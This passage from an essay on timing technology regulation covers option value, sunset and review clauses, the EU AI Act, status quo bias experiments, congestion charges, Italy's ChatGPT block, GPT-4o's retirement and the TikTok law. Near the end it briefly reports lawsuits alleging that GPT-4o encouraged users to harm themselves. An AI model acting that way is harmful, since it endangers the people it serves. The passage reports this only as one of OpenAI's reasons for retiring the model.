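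Suppose the government can lift the ban after one period if the technology proves harmless. The ban then sacrifices only one period's benefit, so B falls to 3 and the average loss from the ban falls to 2.4. The threshold for S falls from 22 to 2, so almost any real dependence would justify acting early.

But a ban meant to be temporary may become permanent. The makers of a substitute may lobby to keep it, or no one may get around to repealing it. B is then 8, and the threshold goes back to 22. Suppose S is 10, so that waiting costs 0.2 × (10 + 10) = 4. The government expected its ban to cost 2.4, but it costs 6.4, so waiting would have been better. If the chance that the ban becomes permanent is q, the threshold is 2 + 20q. With S at 10, the early ban is worth it only if q is below 40 percent.

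The calculation also assumes that the government learns whether the technology is harmful while the ban is in force. That is reasonable for a drug, which a regulator can keep off the market during trials, but much less so for something like Collingridge's motor car, whose effects on air quality became clear only after millions of people were driving. If a ban prevents the government from learning this, it will have no better reason to lift the ban next year than it has today, and the relevant B is probably 8. Evidence might still come from small trials or from a country that permits the technology.

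There is also a limit to how much dependence can add to the loss from waiting. If giving up the technology would be worse than living with its harm, a sensible government would leave it in place, so the loss can be no more than the early harm plus the later harm. If the later harm is 15, the loss from waiting is at most 0.2 × (10 + 15) = 5, and no amount of dependence justifies a permanent ban with a loss of 6.4.

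Politics can instead favor acting early, since a government may fail to pass a late ban even when the ban would do more good than harm. Suppose the later harm is 40 and the companies that would lose from a late ban always block it. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.2 × 50 = 10, and even a permanent early ban is better. Someone who distrusts future legislators therefore has a stronger reason to act early, but should also doubt that those legislators will lift a temporary ban.

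### Adaptive rules

Adaptive rules are attractive because they could offer the protection of an early ban with fewer of its drawbacks. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A planned review requires a regulator to reconsider the rule at intervals. An automatic trigger tightens or loosens the rule when a measurement passes a threshold. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to adopt a specified safeguard if its product reaches a specified capability.

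*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends making such rules the default for emerging technologies, because regulators start with little information and the technologies keep changing. Where extreme outcomes are possible, it also recommends that regulators work through scenarios before there is any sign of those outcomes. That seems right, since a scheduled review is no help after an irreversible disaster. Where companies may evade a rule or the public may turn against it, the paper recommends that regulators also prepare to cope with harm the rule fails to prevent.

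Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, wants legislators to go further and pass laws now that mostly take effect later. If AI caused heavy job losses, for example, one set of laws would raise unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich. If employment grew, a different set would apply. Other rules would tighten on a sliding scale as AI models became more powerful. Skladany argues that legislators would no longer have to guess what will happen, and that companies would know in advance which laws would apply in each case.

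Whether adaptive rules work as intended depends on what happens when they are due for review or expiry. The record of sunset clauses in the United States is mixed. In 1994 Congress banned a range of semi-automatic guns for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004. In 1998 it imposed a three-year ban on new state taxes on internet access, then extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016. The Patriot Act of 2001 included sixteen surveillance provisions due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006.

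These cases are famous, so they cannot show how often laws with sunset clauses lapse. But the restriction on an industry expired, while the tax exemption became permanent. A sunset clause forces a vote, and a well-organised industry is likely to be better prepared for it than the public. If that pattern is common, a temporary ban on a harmful technology may be more likely to lapse too soon than to stay in force.

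Delayed investment leaves an expiring rule with few defenders, but Pindyck (2001) notes that it also makes the policy cheaper to cancel if the harm turns out to be small.

### Review clauses in the EU AI Act

Most recent European Union technology laws include planned reviews. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, scored eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 on fourteen measures of adaptability. About three-quarters require some collection of data on the law's effects, but only the Digital Services Act requires real-time monitoring, and only of very large platforms. Six contain phrases such as "where appropriate" that make an apparently mandatory review optional. Reviews typically come every three to five years, and the first under the Cyber Resilience Act is not due until 2030.

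The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, does somewhat better. Article 112 requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to review the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses every year, and the governance arrangements every four years. It also names developments that could justify amending the law, including technological breakthroughs and new risks to health or fundamental rights. Schrepel calls both intervals "glacial" by the standards of digital technology. Schrepel also objects that the Commission decides for itself whether any of these developments warrants an amendment, which makes the clause "an option left to political convenience".

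The complaint about discretion is the stronger of the two, because the Commission can look at the evidence each year and do nothing. A yearly review is fairly frequent, and amending the law afterwards is likely to be the slow part. Schrepel wants national authorities and other bodies to have the power to start a review when a measurement crosses a set threshold. The EU's treaties give the Commission almost the sole right to propose legislation, so those bodies could force a review but not an amendment.

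*The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) lists other ways to learn under the Act, namely codes of practice and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out systems under a regulator's supervision. Citing Schrepel's own work, the paper describes the Act as potentially one of the most adaptive of the EU's digital laws. Sandboxes could help with the learning problem in the worked example, because they produce evidence about a technology while the rule still binds everyone outside them.

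When former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi called for a pause in the EU's AI Act, Schrepel replied in *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that a pause would only postpone rigid rules. This agrees with the theory of option value, in which a delay is worth something only if it brings information that somebody can use. Schrepel proposed writing thresholds into the Act, such as a number of reported incidents or a level of compliance costs for small companies, above which the EU would have to revise it. Too many incidents would presumably lead to stricter rules, and excessive compliance costs to looser ones. Neither measure would capture products that the Act had deterred companies from developing.

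Schrepel's scores describe how the laws are written. They do not show whether the Commission completes its reviews on time or changes anything as a result, and most of these laws are too new for there to be much evidence either way.

### Enforcing a trigger after dependence has formed

Even if legislators pass triggers and sliding scales early, governments have to enforce them late, and better drafting cannot entirely remove that weakness. A rule that tightens as AI models become more powerful will be most restrictive when the models are probably also bringing in the most money and being used for the most work. Skladany counts it as an advantage that legislators "could always change" adaptive laws, but companies can also ask for changes when a trigger is about to restrict them.

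For example, a 1997 American law tied doctors' fees under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, to a formula that cut them automatically if spending grew too fast. The formula cut fees in 2002. Congress passed 17 laws between 2003 and 2014 to override later cuts, and abolished the formula in 2015. Doctors depended on the income and patients on the doctors, so each year it was easier to postpone the cut than to let it happen.

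With a trigger, opponents of a restriction still need a majority to stop it, whereas supporters would otherwise need one to pass it after dependence has formed. This gives supporters a considerable advantage in a legislature where a committee or a second chamber can block a bill. The doctors' allies prevailed, but they had to go back to Congress repeatedly. If investors expect the government to enforce a trigger, it can also give them the early warning that weakens Tullock's trap.

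Opponents may not need to repeal a trigger if they can dispute the measurement. Skladany suggests tying some rules to job losses and others to AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. Employment falls for many reasons, so a company could argue for years about whether AI was responsible. A developer that controls the benchmark testing could avoid looking hard for a capability that would bring stricter rules. An independent tester would help if the legislature pays for one and gives it access before the threshold is close.

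If-then commitments leave even more to the company's judgment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made them, typically promising stronger safeguards once a model could help a novice build a weapon of mass destruction. Skladany objects that such promises do not cover every developer, carry no penalties and let private firms decide what is safe enough. The firm also makes that decision when keeping the promise could delay a valuable product.

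Another approach is to use the early rule to keep switching costs down. Suppose that in the worked example S would reach 40 if the government did nothing. Waiting would then cost 0.2 × 50 = 10, so even a permanent ban, at 6.4, would be better. But suppose a rule costing 1 held S to 10 by making institutions maintain a working alternative to the technology. Waiting would then cost 4, or 5 including the rule, which is better than the permanent ban. The government can adopt such a rule before anyone knows whether the technology is harmful, and the rule has most of its effect before the companies that might oppose it have much revenue to defend. However, institutions must pay every year for a fallback they may never use, so they will be tempted to let it decay.

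## Laboratory evidence on status quo bias

In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, unbiased voters turn down a good reform. Real people may also favour an option just because it is already in place, which would give an established technology a further advantage. Economists and psychologists have tested for this bias since the 1980s, often by giving different groups the same choice and changing only which option is the existing one.

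### The same policy, existing or new

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard, most of them in the first year of an MBA. The students answered in class and received no payment. In one question, a highway safety commission had to divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. Some students chose among four ways of splitting the money. Others learned that the commission already used one of the four, and chose whether to keep it or switch to another. Spending 70 percent on cars and 30 percent on roads was the choice of 18 percent of students when all four splits were new, 52 percent when it was the current split, and 16 percent when another split was current.

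That was one of the largest effects. The pooled results from the six questions of this kind roughly fit a formula. If a fraction N of people choose an option under neutral wording, about 0.17 + 0.83N choose it when it is the existing option, and about 0.83N choose it when another option is. The results look as if one person in six always kept the existing option and everyone else ignored which one that was. If two options would split people evenly under neutral wording, about 59% would choose whichever was already in place.

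In another question, though, the students only partly followed existing policy. They had to divide water between a town and its farmers during a drought. Depending on the version, the previous water commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet. The students gave it an average of 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000, respectively. Raising the old allocation by 200,000 acre-feet raised the new one by only about 47,000.

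In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated the budget question and three others with two groups of just over 300 Americans, after registering their plans. They found the bias in the safety budget, in an inherited investment and in a choice between college jobs, but little or none in the choice of a new car's colour. The bias was strongest for the budget, where the odds of choosing a given split were at least 2.4 times as high when it was current policy as when it was an alternative.

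The question about car colour is an exception. A buyer can change the colour just by telling the dealer and knows exactly what will arrive. In the other questions, people could imagine drawbacks to switching that nobody had mentioned, such as having to make new friends after moving for a job. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this may explain the difference. If so, these experiments partly measure sensible guesses about switching costs. That probably isn't all they measure, because a weaker bias still appeared in the investment question, which stated that taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant.

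In 2009, Christian Crandall, Scott Eidelman and colleagues told some American adults that the harsh interrogation of suspects was a new practice, and told others that it had gone on for more than 40 years. The second group supported it more and thought it more justified. People may take a long history as evidence that a practice works, or at least that it has not led to disaster. This is sometimes reasonable, since a technology in use for 40 years has a safety record and a new one does not. But long use does not guarantee safety, as leaded petrol was on sale for decades despite being harmful.

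### The price of giving something up

The economist Ronald Coase is known for the idea that if people can bargain at no cost, who owns something at the start doesn't affect the outcome. Applied to regulation, this would mean it hardly matters whether the law first permits a polluting product or bans it, because the people who gain from the product and the people it harms would bargain their way to the same result. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) tested the idea with coffee mugs in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*.

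In the first experiment of their 1990 paper on the endowment effect, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs worth $6 to half of a class of 44 students at Cornell University. They then ran four markets and carried out the trades from one, picked at random. Since chance had decided who got a mug, the owners should have valued mugs no more than the other students did, and about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. Only one to four did in each market. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer would pay only $2.25 to $2.75.

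Before trading goods, the students practised with tokens that they could exchange for a stated sum of cash. Over four experiments, they made 91 percent of the token trades that theory predicts, but only 31 percent of the predicted trades in mugs, pens and binoculars. Kahneman and colleagues attributed this to the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more once they own it. They explained the effect by loss aversion: an owner counts giving up the mug as a loss, whereas a buyer counts getting one as a gain. They saw no sign that experience reduced the effect. But in their largest experiment, with 74 students, owners' prices fell from 3.8 times buyers' prices in the first mug market to 1.8 times in the last.

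Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that gaps between selling and buying prices come from the way experimenters ask for prices. People who are used to haggling may ask for more than a thing is worth to them, even when this cannot help them. Plott and Zeiler explained the pricing method carefully, gave participants paid practice and kept their answers anonymous, and the gap for mugs disappeared. However, Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden reported in 2011 that a gap remained for lotteries under much the same procedure.

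The token markets partly answer Plott and Zeiler, because a habit of haggling should have affected tokens as well. But each student knew exactly what a token was worth, and someone who has no idea what a mug is worth may be more likely to fall back on habit. A later critique, *Experimenting with the Coase theorem*, sets out four possible explanations of the mug results and concludes that only the endowment effect is at odds with Coase's theorem.

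The untrained students are probably the better guide to how voters would respond to regulation, because voters get no paid practice in putting a price on a ban. The endowment effect may not apply to manufacturers, since they make their products to sell, and Kahneman and colleagues expected no such effect for goods that people hold only to resell. If that is right, the effect makes a technology harder to regulate mainly because its users value what they already have, though manufacturers still have ordinary financial reasons to resist.

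### Loss aversion or inertia

Researchers often measure loss aversion by asking how large a possible win people would need to accept an equal chance of losing a given sum. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 607 estimates from 150 articles, Alexander Brown and colleagues put the average ratio of win to loss at 1.96. At that ratio, a typical person would risk losing $100 on a coin toss only if they could win about $196. Lukasz Walasek and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from a smaller set of gambling experiments and got a ratio of 1.31.

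If attitudes to gambling carry over to policy, the gap between these estimates matters. A user would welcome a restriction that cost them $100 only if it brought them at least $196 in benefits on the first estimate, or $131 on the second. Many restrictions whose benefits exceed their costs would therefore be unwelcome on the first estimate but welcome on the second.

David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that loss aversion may not be the reason people keep what they have. In most of these experiments, keeping the existing option requires no action, so people with no strong preference may keep it out of inertia. Gal's example is an offer to swap a coin for one of the same value from a different mint. Most people would decline, though they would lose nothing by accepting. Inertia could explain some of the mug results too, but it would have to be fairly strong to make students turn down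 a dollar or two of profit.

If status quo bias comes from loss aversion, users would fight a late ban and resent it afterwards. If the bias comes from inertia, they would do little to stop the ban, and once they had switched to a substitute, their inertia would help keep it in place. A platform such as Uber might still get inert users to protest, since pressing a button takes little effort.

Surveys and records of real consumers show a strong preference for the status quo but do not settle what causes it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2 percent preferred what they had, and 5.7 percent preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with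 the unreliable supply, 58.3 percent preferred what they had, and 5.8 percent preferred the more reliable service. But the customers were not randomly assigned to these groups, and people who live with power cuts may have bought generators or learned to manage. If so, their answers reflect dependence on the service they had and need not involve any bias.

Car insurance provides a similar case, in which most drivers kept the default set by law. Xiao and colleagues cite a comparison of Pennsylvania and New Jersey, where drivers could choose between a full right to sue after an accident and cheaper insurance with a limited right. Pennsylvania drivers had the full right unless they gave it up, and 75 percent kept it. New Jersey drivers had the limited right unless they paid extra for the full one, and 20 percent did. Many drivers may never have thought about the choice, which would make them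 more likely to keep the default.

### Promising before the money arrives

If people mind losing what they have more than missing out on what they have yet to receive, they should be more willing to give up money before it arrives. Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi used this idea in a savings scheme called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agree in advance to save part of their future pay rises.

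Breman (2011), in *Give more tomorrow*, tried a similar approach with monthly charity donors. In two field trials, donors were asked to increase their contributions either immediately, in one month or in two months. On average, they agreed to significantly larger increases when the increases would start later, and the difference persisted in follow-up data.

The trials are good evidence that people promise more when they can pay later, but weak evidence about loss aversion. Breman's donors would pay from the same kind of monthly income as before, not from a pay rise, and may have promised more simply because they cared less about a cost two months away. Breman's explanation is that donors enjoy feeling generous when they commit, and bear the cost only when they pay.

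Kellner, Reinstein and Riener (2018), in *Ex-ante Commitments to “Give if you Win” Exceed Donations After a Win*, ran five experiments without the delay. The 1,363 participants, mostly students, had a chance of winning a small prize. The researchers asked some participants to promise part of the prize to charity just before the result, and asked others to donate just after they had won. The promises were 25 percent larger on average than the donations. In an experiment with non-students and a £10 prize, participants promised 19 percent of it beforehand, while winners gave 10 percent afterwards. In the largest experiment, the figures were 27 and 25 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

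Loss aversion can explain this if winners begin to think of the prize as their own as soon as they hear the result. Another explanation is that a promise is a cheap way to look or feel generous, since the person may never have to pay. If so, people with a 10 percent chance of winning should promise more than people with a 50 percent chance. Kellner and colleagues found no sign that they did, though the study had too few participants to rule it out.

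An advance promise is of little use if people break it. In the £10 experiment, 30 winners who had promised a donation got an unexpected chance to change it. None reduced it, and four increased it. In another of the five experiments, winners had to make the payment themselves, and 12 of the 20 who had promised to pay did.

*The Pledging Puzzle* (Andreoni and Serra-Garcia, 2021) is much less encouraging. When participants were asked for an immediate gift, 31 percent gave. Letting participants pledge and then pay a week later raised the share who eventually gave to only 35 percent. Among people who chose to pledge when they could have given at once, 70 percent broke the pledge. A thank-you email shortly after the pledge brought this below 50 percent. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia think some people pledge as an easy way to avoid saying no to a fundraiser.

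People may therefore make promises in advance partly because they can easily break them later. A company might accept a distant restriction for the same reason these participants pledged. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI firms promise to donate part of any extreme future profits, though that promise would at least be legally binding.

Together, the experiments modestly support the idea that people give up future gains more readily than what they already have. The clearest test involved only a few pounds or euros, and the winners had owned their prizes for only a few moments. People who have lived on an income for ten years may be much more attached to it. None of the participants faced a rule that took the money whether or not they agreed.

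### The reversal test

A preference for the existing state can also be justified. Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to check, using the example of a safe technology that would raise human intelligence. Many people think its long-term effects on society would be bad. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether it would be good to lower intelligence instead. Someone who rejects both changes must think the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it. That could be true, but it can be true of very few levels, so the person should explain why it is true of the present one. Without an explanation, it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias.

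A legislator could use the test on a limit for pesticide residue in food. If a farmers' group opposes a lower limit, the legislator could ask whether it would support a higher one and, if not, why the present limit is right. The group may have a good answer, for example that a regulator chose the limit after careful trials. Such an answer is harder to give for a limit that officials guessed at thirty years ago, or for a level of use that nobody chose.

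Bostrom and Ord accept that the cost of a transition can also be a good reason to oppose a change. They write that few people doubt that metric units are better, but that the cost of switching could still outweigh the benefit to the United States. Another acceptable reason is that people have little to gain from a change and a great deal to lose.

Since people can easily exaggerate the burden of a transition, Bostrom and Ord added a double reversal test. Suppose 10,000 cars enter a city centre each day, and residents oppose both a cut to 8,000 and a rise to 12,000. A new factory would raise traffic to 12,000, so the city introduces a charge that keeps it at 10,000. Years later the factory closes, and if the charge stays, traffic will fall to 8,000. If the residents would not scrap the charge to bring the cars back, they don't think 8,000 is too few. Nor can they say that adjusting to less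 traffic is too great a burden, because they are now willing to adjust. Unless the main burden was setting up the charge, their original objection to the cut looks like status quo bias.

The test is less useful for bans. Bostrom and Ord note that it is less conclusive for very large changes, since the best level is more likely to lie within a wide range. When a product is either legal or illegal, there is also no change in the opposite direction to consider. A regulator could instead ask whether it would approve the product today if nobody used it yet. If not, the case for leaving the product on sale has to rest on switching costs, which the regulator can try to estimate. Similarly, a legislature could ask whether it would pass an old ban today if the product were already legal.

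### From students to legislatures

Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the bias to be stronger outside the laboratory. Officials may have defended an existing policy in public or lived with it for years, and their organisations may press them to keep it. Officials also may not notice that they have a choice, whereas the questionnaires always listed the alternatives.

The effect may also be weaker for companies and legislatures, because a company with billions at stake can pay analysts to compare the options, and campaigners will make sure that a legislature hears about alternatives. Samuelson and Zeckhauser did ask students to act as airline managers, who leased aircraft for one year and then chose again under a new forecast, with no cost to switching. Under a bad forecast, 57 percent of those who had started with a good one chose the larger fleet, compared with 43 percent of those making their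 first choice. But the two groups had only 28 and 23 students, so the difference could easily be chance, and nobody lost money by choosing badly.

Olson's argument about concentrated losers also implies that legislatures do not make decisions the way survey respondents do. A late restriction may fail because of lobbying or real switching costs, so its failure alone is not evidence of status quo bias.

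Still, Samuelson and Zeckhauser's formula gives a rough idea of how much the bias could matter if voters behaved like the students they tested. Suppose people choose between restricting a product and leaving it alone. If the product is already in free use, the restriction needs the support of about 60 percent of people under neutral wording to win a majority, since 0.83 × 0.60 is about 0.5. Once the restriction is in force, 40 percent is enough to keep it, since 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.40 is also about 0.5. Restrictions with support between those levels, whether well or badly designed, would survive if legislators had passed them early but fail if they were proposed late.

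When nobody uses a technology yet, it is unclear what people will regard as the status quo. A ban would leave their daily lives unchanged but add a new law, so supporters can present it as keeping things as they are, and the manufacturer can present it as new interference. A sentence or two about current policy changed many of the students' answers, so the description could affect whether an early ban passes.

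## What happened when rules and products were introduced or withdrawn

Under Samuelson and Zeckhauser's formula, a restriction should gain about 17 percentage points of support simply by becoming the existing policy, a prediction that can be checked against real events. Several cities have begun charging drivers for roads that used to be free, and pollsters surveyed residents before and after. Governments and companies have also withdrawn popular digital products, sometimes overnight, from people who relied on them.

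Polls measure how much people dislike a change, not whether they can stop it. A restriction can survive majority opposition if a court or a budget protects it, or fail despite little opposition if a single official declines to enforce it.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

In January 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers between €1 and €2 each time they crossed the inner-city boundary on a weekday. People had driven there free for generations, so the restriction came late. The mayor had promised voters in 2002 that there would be no road tolls, but the small Green Party then made a trial of tolls its condition for supporting a Social Democratic national government.

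*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compares six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on Stockholm's congestion charge. Among those with an opinion, support fell from 43 percent in 2004 to 34 percent in 2005, just before the trial. By April 2006, four months into the trial, it was 53 percent. The city withdrew the charge at the end of July, and in September 53 percent of voters voted to bring it back. It returned in 2007, and support reached 65 percent that December and 68 percent in 2011.

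The first jump, of 19 points, is close to the 17 that the formula predicts. The formula does not predict the further rise of 15 points over the next five years, so something else probably contributed too.

Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and congestion by 30 to 50 percent. The usual explanation for the rise in support is that residents saw the charge working, but Eliasson found that their beliefs about its effect on congestion hardly changed. Somewhat more people saw a benefit in 2006 than before the trial, but by 2010 beliefs were roughly back to their 2004 level, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point.

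Self-interest does not explain the change either. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, support should rise only among people who turn out to have gained. Yet support among car owners who often paid the charge rose from a low of 15 percent to 53 percent in 2011. Some of them may have gained from shorter journeys, and the drivers who hated the charge most may have stopped crossing the boundary and so left the group. But support also fell and then rose among people with no car, who never had to pay. This looks more like people getting used to a rule than discovering that they had gained from it.

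People may also have resigned themselves to the charge. Eliasson cites evidence that people view a road charge more favourably if they think it is inevitable. But the charge was not in force at the time of the September 2006 vote, and voters could have kept it off by voting no. This also makes status quo bias a less convincing explanation, since free roads were arguably the status quo that day, although seven months of paying may have changed what felt normal. Resignation better explains the later polls, by which time no party wanted to abolish the charge.

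Drivers also adapted without noticing. Private car trips across the boundary fell by around 30 percent, but the reductions drivers reported added up to only 5 to 10 percent. A change people don't notice can't have been very hard for them, so adapting was probably easier than they had feared. People also forgot that their opinions had changed. In spring 2006, 29 percent of respondents said they had become more positive about the charge that year. In a 2007 survey, only 13 percent remembered becoming more positive.

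Party politics probably explains some of the later rise. The centre-right parties, which had opposed the charge, won the 2006 election and agreed to spend the revenue on a new motorway bypass. Eliasson thinks this turned a moral quarrel about cars into a technical question that fewer people felt strongly about.

Researchers tried to separate these explanations in Gothenburg, where a similar charge began in 2013. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, surveyed residents twice by post and concluded that status quo bias was the main reason support rose. None of the rise came from benefits being larger than people had expected. Hess and Börjesson (2019), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, reached a similar conclusion from four cities. Both conclusions depend partly on ruling out other explanations, so the effect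 attributed to status quo bias could include unmeasured influences.

Support for Stockholm's congestion charges fell when the city changed them, as we would expect if people mainly support whatever is in place. Börjesson's *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support had passed 70 percent by 2013 but dropped to 60 percent in 2016, when the city raised the peak charge by 75 percent and extended the system to a motorway. Support for the motorway charge rose from 47 to 53 percent once it was in place.

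### Votes in Gothenburg and Edinburgh

Gothenburg's residents were harder to win over. Only 27 percent supported the charge just before it began, and in a referendum in September 2014, 55 percent voted to abolish it. Politicians kept it anyway. The vote was only advisory, and they had already committed the revenue to a package of transport projects, including a rail tunnel whose estimated benefits were less than half its cost. The charge now had defenders like those Tullock described, except that they were public bodies protecting a budget.

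Transport & Environment, a campaign group, points out in *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* that Edinburgh held its referendum before any congestion charge began, and a clear majority rejected the plan. The group thinks the order made the difference. Opponents of Stockholm's charge had asked for a referendum because they expected to win, and they might well have won if it had been held before the trial, when about two-thirds of people with an opinion opposed the charge.

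Pollsters can measure support after a charge begins only in cities that go ahead, which creates a selection effect. Edinburgh's voters might have come to support a charge, as Stockholm's did, or they might have stayed hostile. Opposition also fell after three Norwegian cities introduced tolls, but a majority came to support them only in Bergen. A politician who introduces an unpopular charge can therefore expect opposition to soften, but not necessarily to disappear.

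### New York's toll

New York has charged most cars $9 to enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street since January 2025. *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing* (Trotter, 2026) describes how Hochul, the state's governor, halted the plan weeks before its original start in June 2024, revived it at a lower price, and later became its most visible champion.

In December 2024, 51 percent of New York State voters opposed the revived congestion pricing plan and 29 percent supported it, according to Siena Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2024). In the *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025), the share who wanted to keep the toll was 33 percent in March, 39 percent in May and 37 percent in June, while the share who wanted to end it was 40, 41 and 44 percent. Opinion changed more in New York City, where support rose from 32 percent in December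 to 42 percent in March and opposition fell from 56 to 35 percent, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Siena Poll Support for Congestion Pricing Keeps Rising* (2025).

Some of the rise after December may come from a change in the wording of the question. The December question was about Governor Hochul's plan to bring the toll back. The later ones asked whether the toll should remain or go, and gave her argument for it and President Trump's against it. The Partnership for New York City, a business group that backs the toll, reported a poll early in 2025 in which 27 percent of the state's voters supported it and 47 percent opposed it, almost the same as in December. Yet 59 percent of voters in that poll said Trump should allow it to continue. Many people evidently disliked the toll but didn't want the president to remove it. Status quo bias would produce this result, although some of them may have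 objected to federal interference.

The president tried to end New York's congestion toll. His transport secretary moved to revoke federal approval in February 2025, but a judge ruled the attempt unlawful in March 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Federal Judge Backs MTA in New York Congestion Toll Case*. By then the toll had raised $562 million in a year, and the transit authority expected it to finance $15 billion of improvements. A governor had been able to stop the toll with one announcement before it began, but the federal government failed to stop it once it was running. The comparison is imperfect because the governor had more legal control over the toll than the federal government did, but a plurality of the state's voters opposed it in both periods.

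Hochul won re-election in November 2026, and in *Election Recap*, Colon (2026) counts the result as a victory for supporters of the toll. An election involves too many other issues to be good evidence of that, but Hochul did defend a toll she had once feared and still win.

### Smoking in French bars

Many smokers are physically addicted, so they depend on cigarettes more strongly than most drivers depend on a free road. France banned smoking in bars, cafés and restaurants in January 2008. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* reports that 29 percent of smokers supported a ban in bars before the law, 61 percent about a year after it and 77 percent about five years after it. Among non-smokers, support rose from 62 percent to 82 percent and then 88 percent.

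Smokers' support rose by 32 points at the first follow-up, nearly twice what the formula predicts, so status quo bias probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Some smokers may have liked the cleaner indoor air, or found that the ban helped them smoke less. Attitudes to smoking may also have been changing anyway, and these figures include no comparison with a place without a ban.

Fears about the consequences can also fade. Before Ireland banned smoking in all indoor workplaces in 2004, people worried mainly that pubs would lose jobs and trade, according to *Before and after study of bar workers' perceptions*. But smokers in both countries could still buy cigarettes and smoke them outside, and drivers in Stockholm and New York could pay, travel at another time or take the train. None of these rules banned a product or put its makers out of business, so their success is better evidence about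 moderate restrictions introduced late than about product bans.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Users have fewer ways to adjust when a product disappears. On 31 March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much of this data to train its models and did not check users' ages. In response, OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

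*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, 2023) used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half relative to output elsewhere in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. Italians also searched more for tools that disguise a user's location and made more use of Tor, a network that does the same. The paper concludes that people quickly got round the block but lost some working time doing so.

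This resembles the outage test of dependence, but the result is less clear. In a larger follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky examined more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The larger sample makes the later paper the better guide, and it does not suggest that Italian programmers as a whole were badly dependent on the product. Few firms could have rebuilt their work around ChatGPT in the four months before the ban, so the same block would probably do much more damage now.

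The authority got much of what it wanted. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after publishing more information about its use of data, adding a form for people who objected to that use, and asking Italian users to confirm their age. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, had called the block disproportionate, but the authority was independent and did not need the government's approval. A regulator with that independence could win concessions even while users were annoyed, at least for a month. But the block never fully stopped determined users, who found ways around it.

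### The retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which many users liked for its warm manner. Users protested at once, and about a day later chief executive Sam Altman said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back.

Huiqian Lai later analysed 1,482 social media posts from the #Keep4o protest. Some users had built their work around the model, and others had become attached to it as a companion. Lai found that the loss of choice was important in turning individual complaints into a collective protest. These users strongly disliked the change even though the replacement cost nothing extra and was better at most tasks. But people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users, so the study cannot show how common these feelings were.

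On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day.

The 0.1 percent figure understates the attachment, because people who used ChatGPT for free could no longer choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be about 2 percent of those who had the choice. Even so, most people had moved to the newer models within six months. Changing the default seems to have been enough to move them, which is consistent with Gal and Rucker's inertia explanation, while a small minority felt a real loss.

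Users may have felt as strongly in February as in August, but they had less bargaining power. In August OpenAI could not be sure how many subscribers would leave. By January it had months of data on who still used GPT-4o, and it had reasons to retire the model, including lawsuits alleging that it had encouraged users to harm themselves. OpenAI was also replacing one of its products with another, so it could expect to keep most of the revenue. A regulator that banned a company's only product would face opposition from the company as well as its users.

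### The TikTok law

In March 2024, Congress was considering a bill to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, used its app to urge people to call their representatives. The calls overwhelmed congressional offices, and a House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day. In April, Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell. After that, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok would face large fines.

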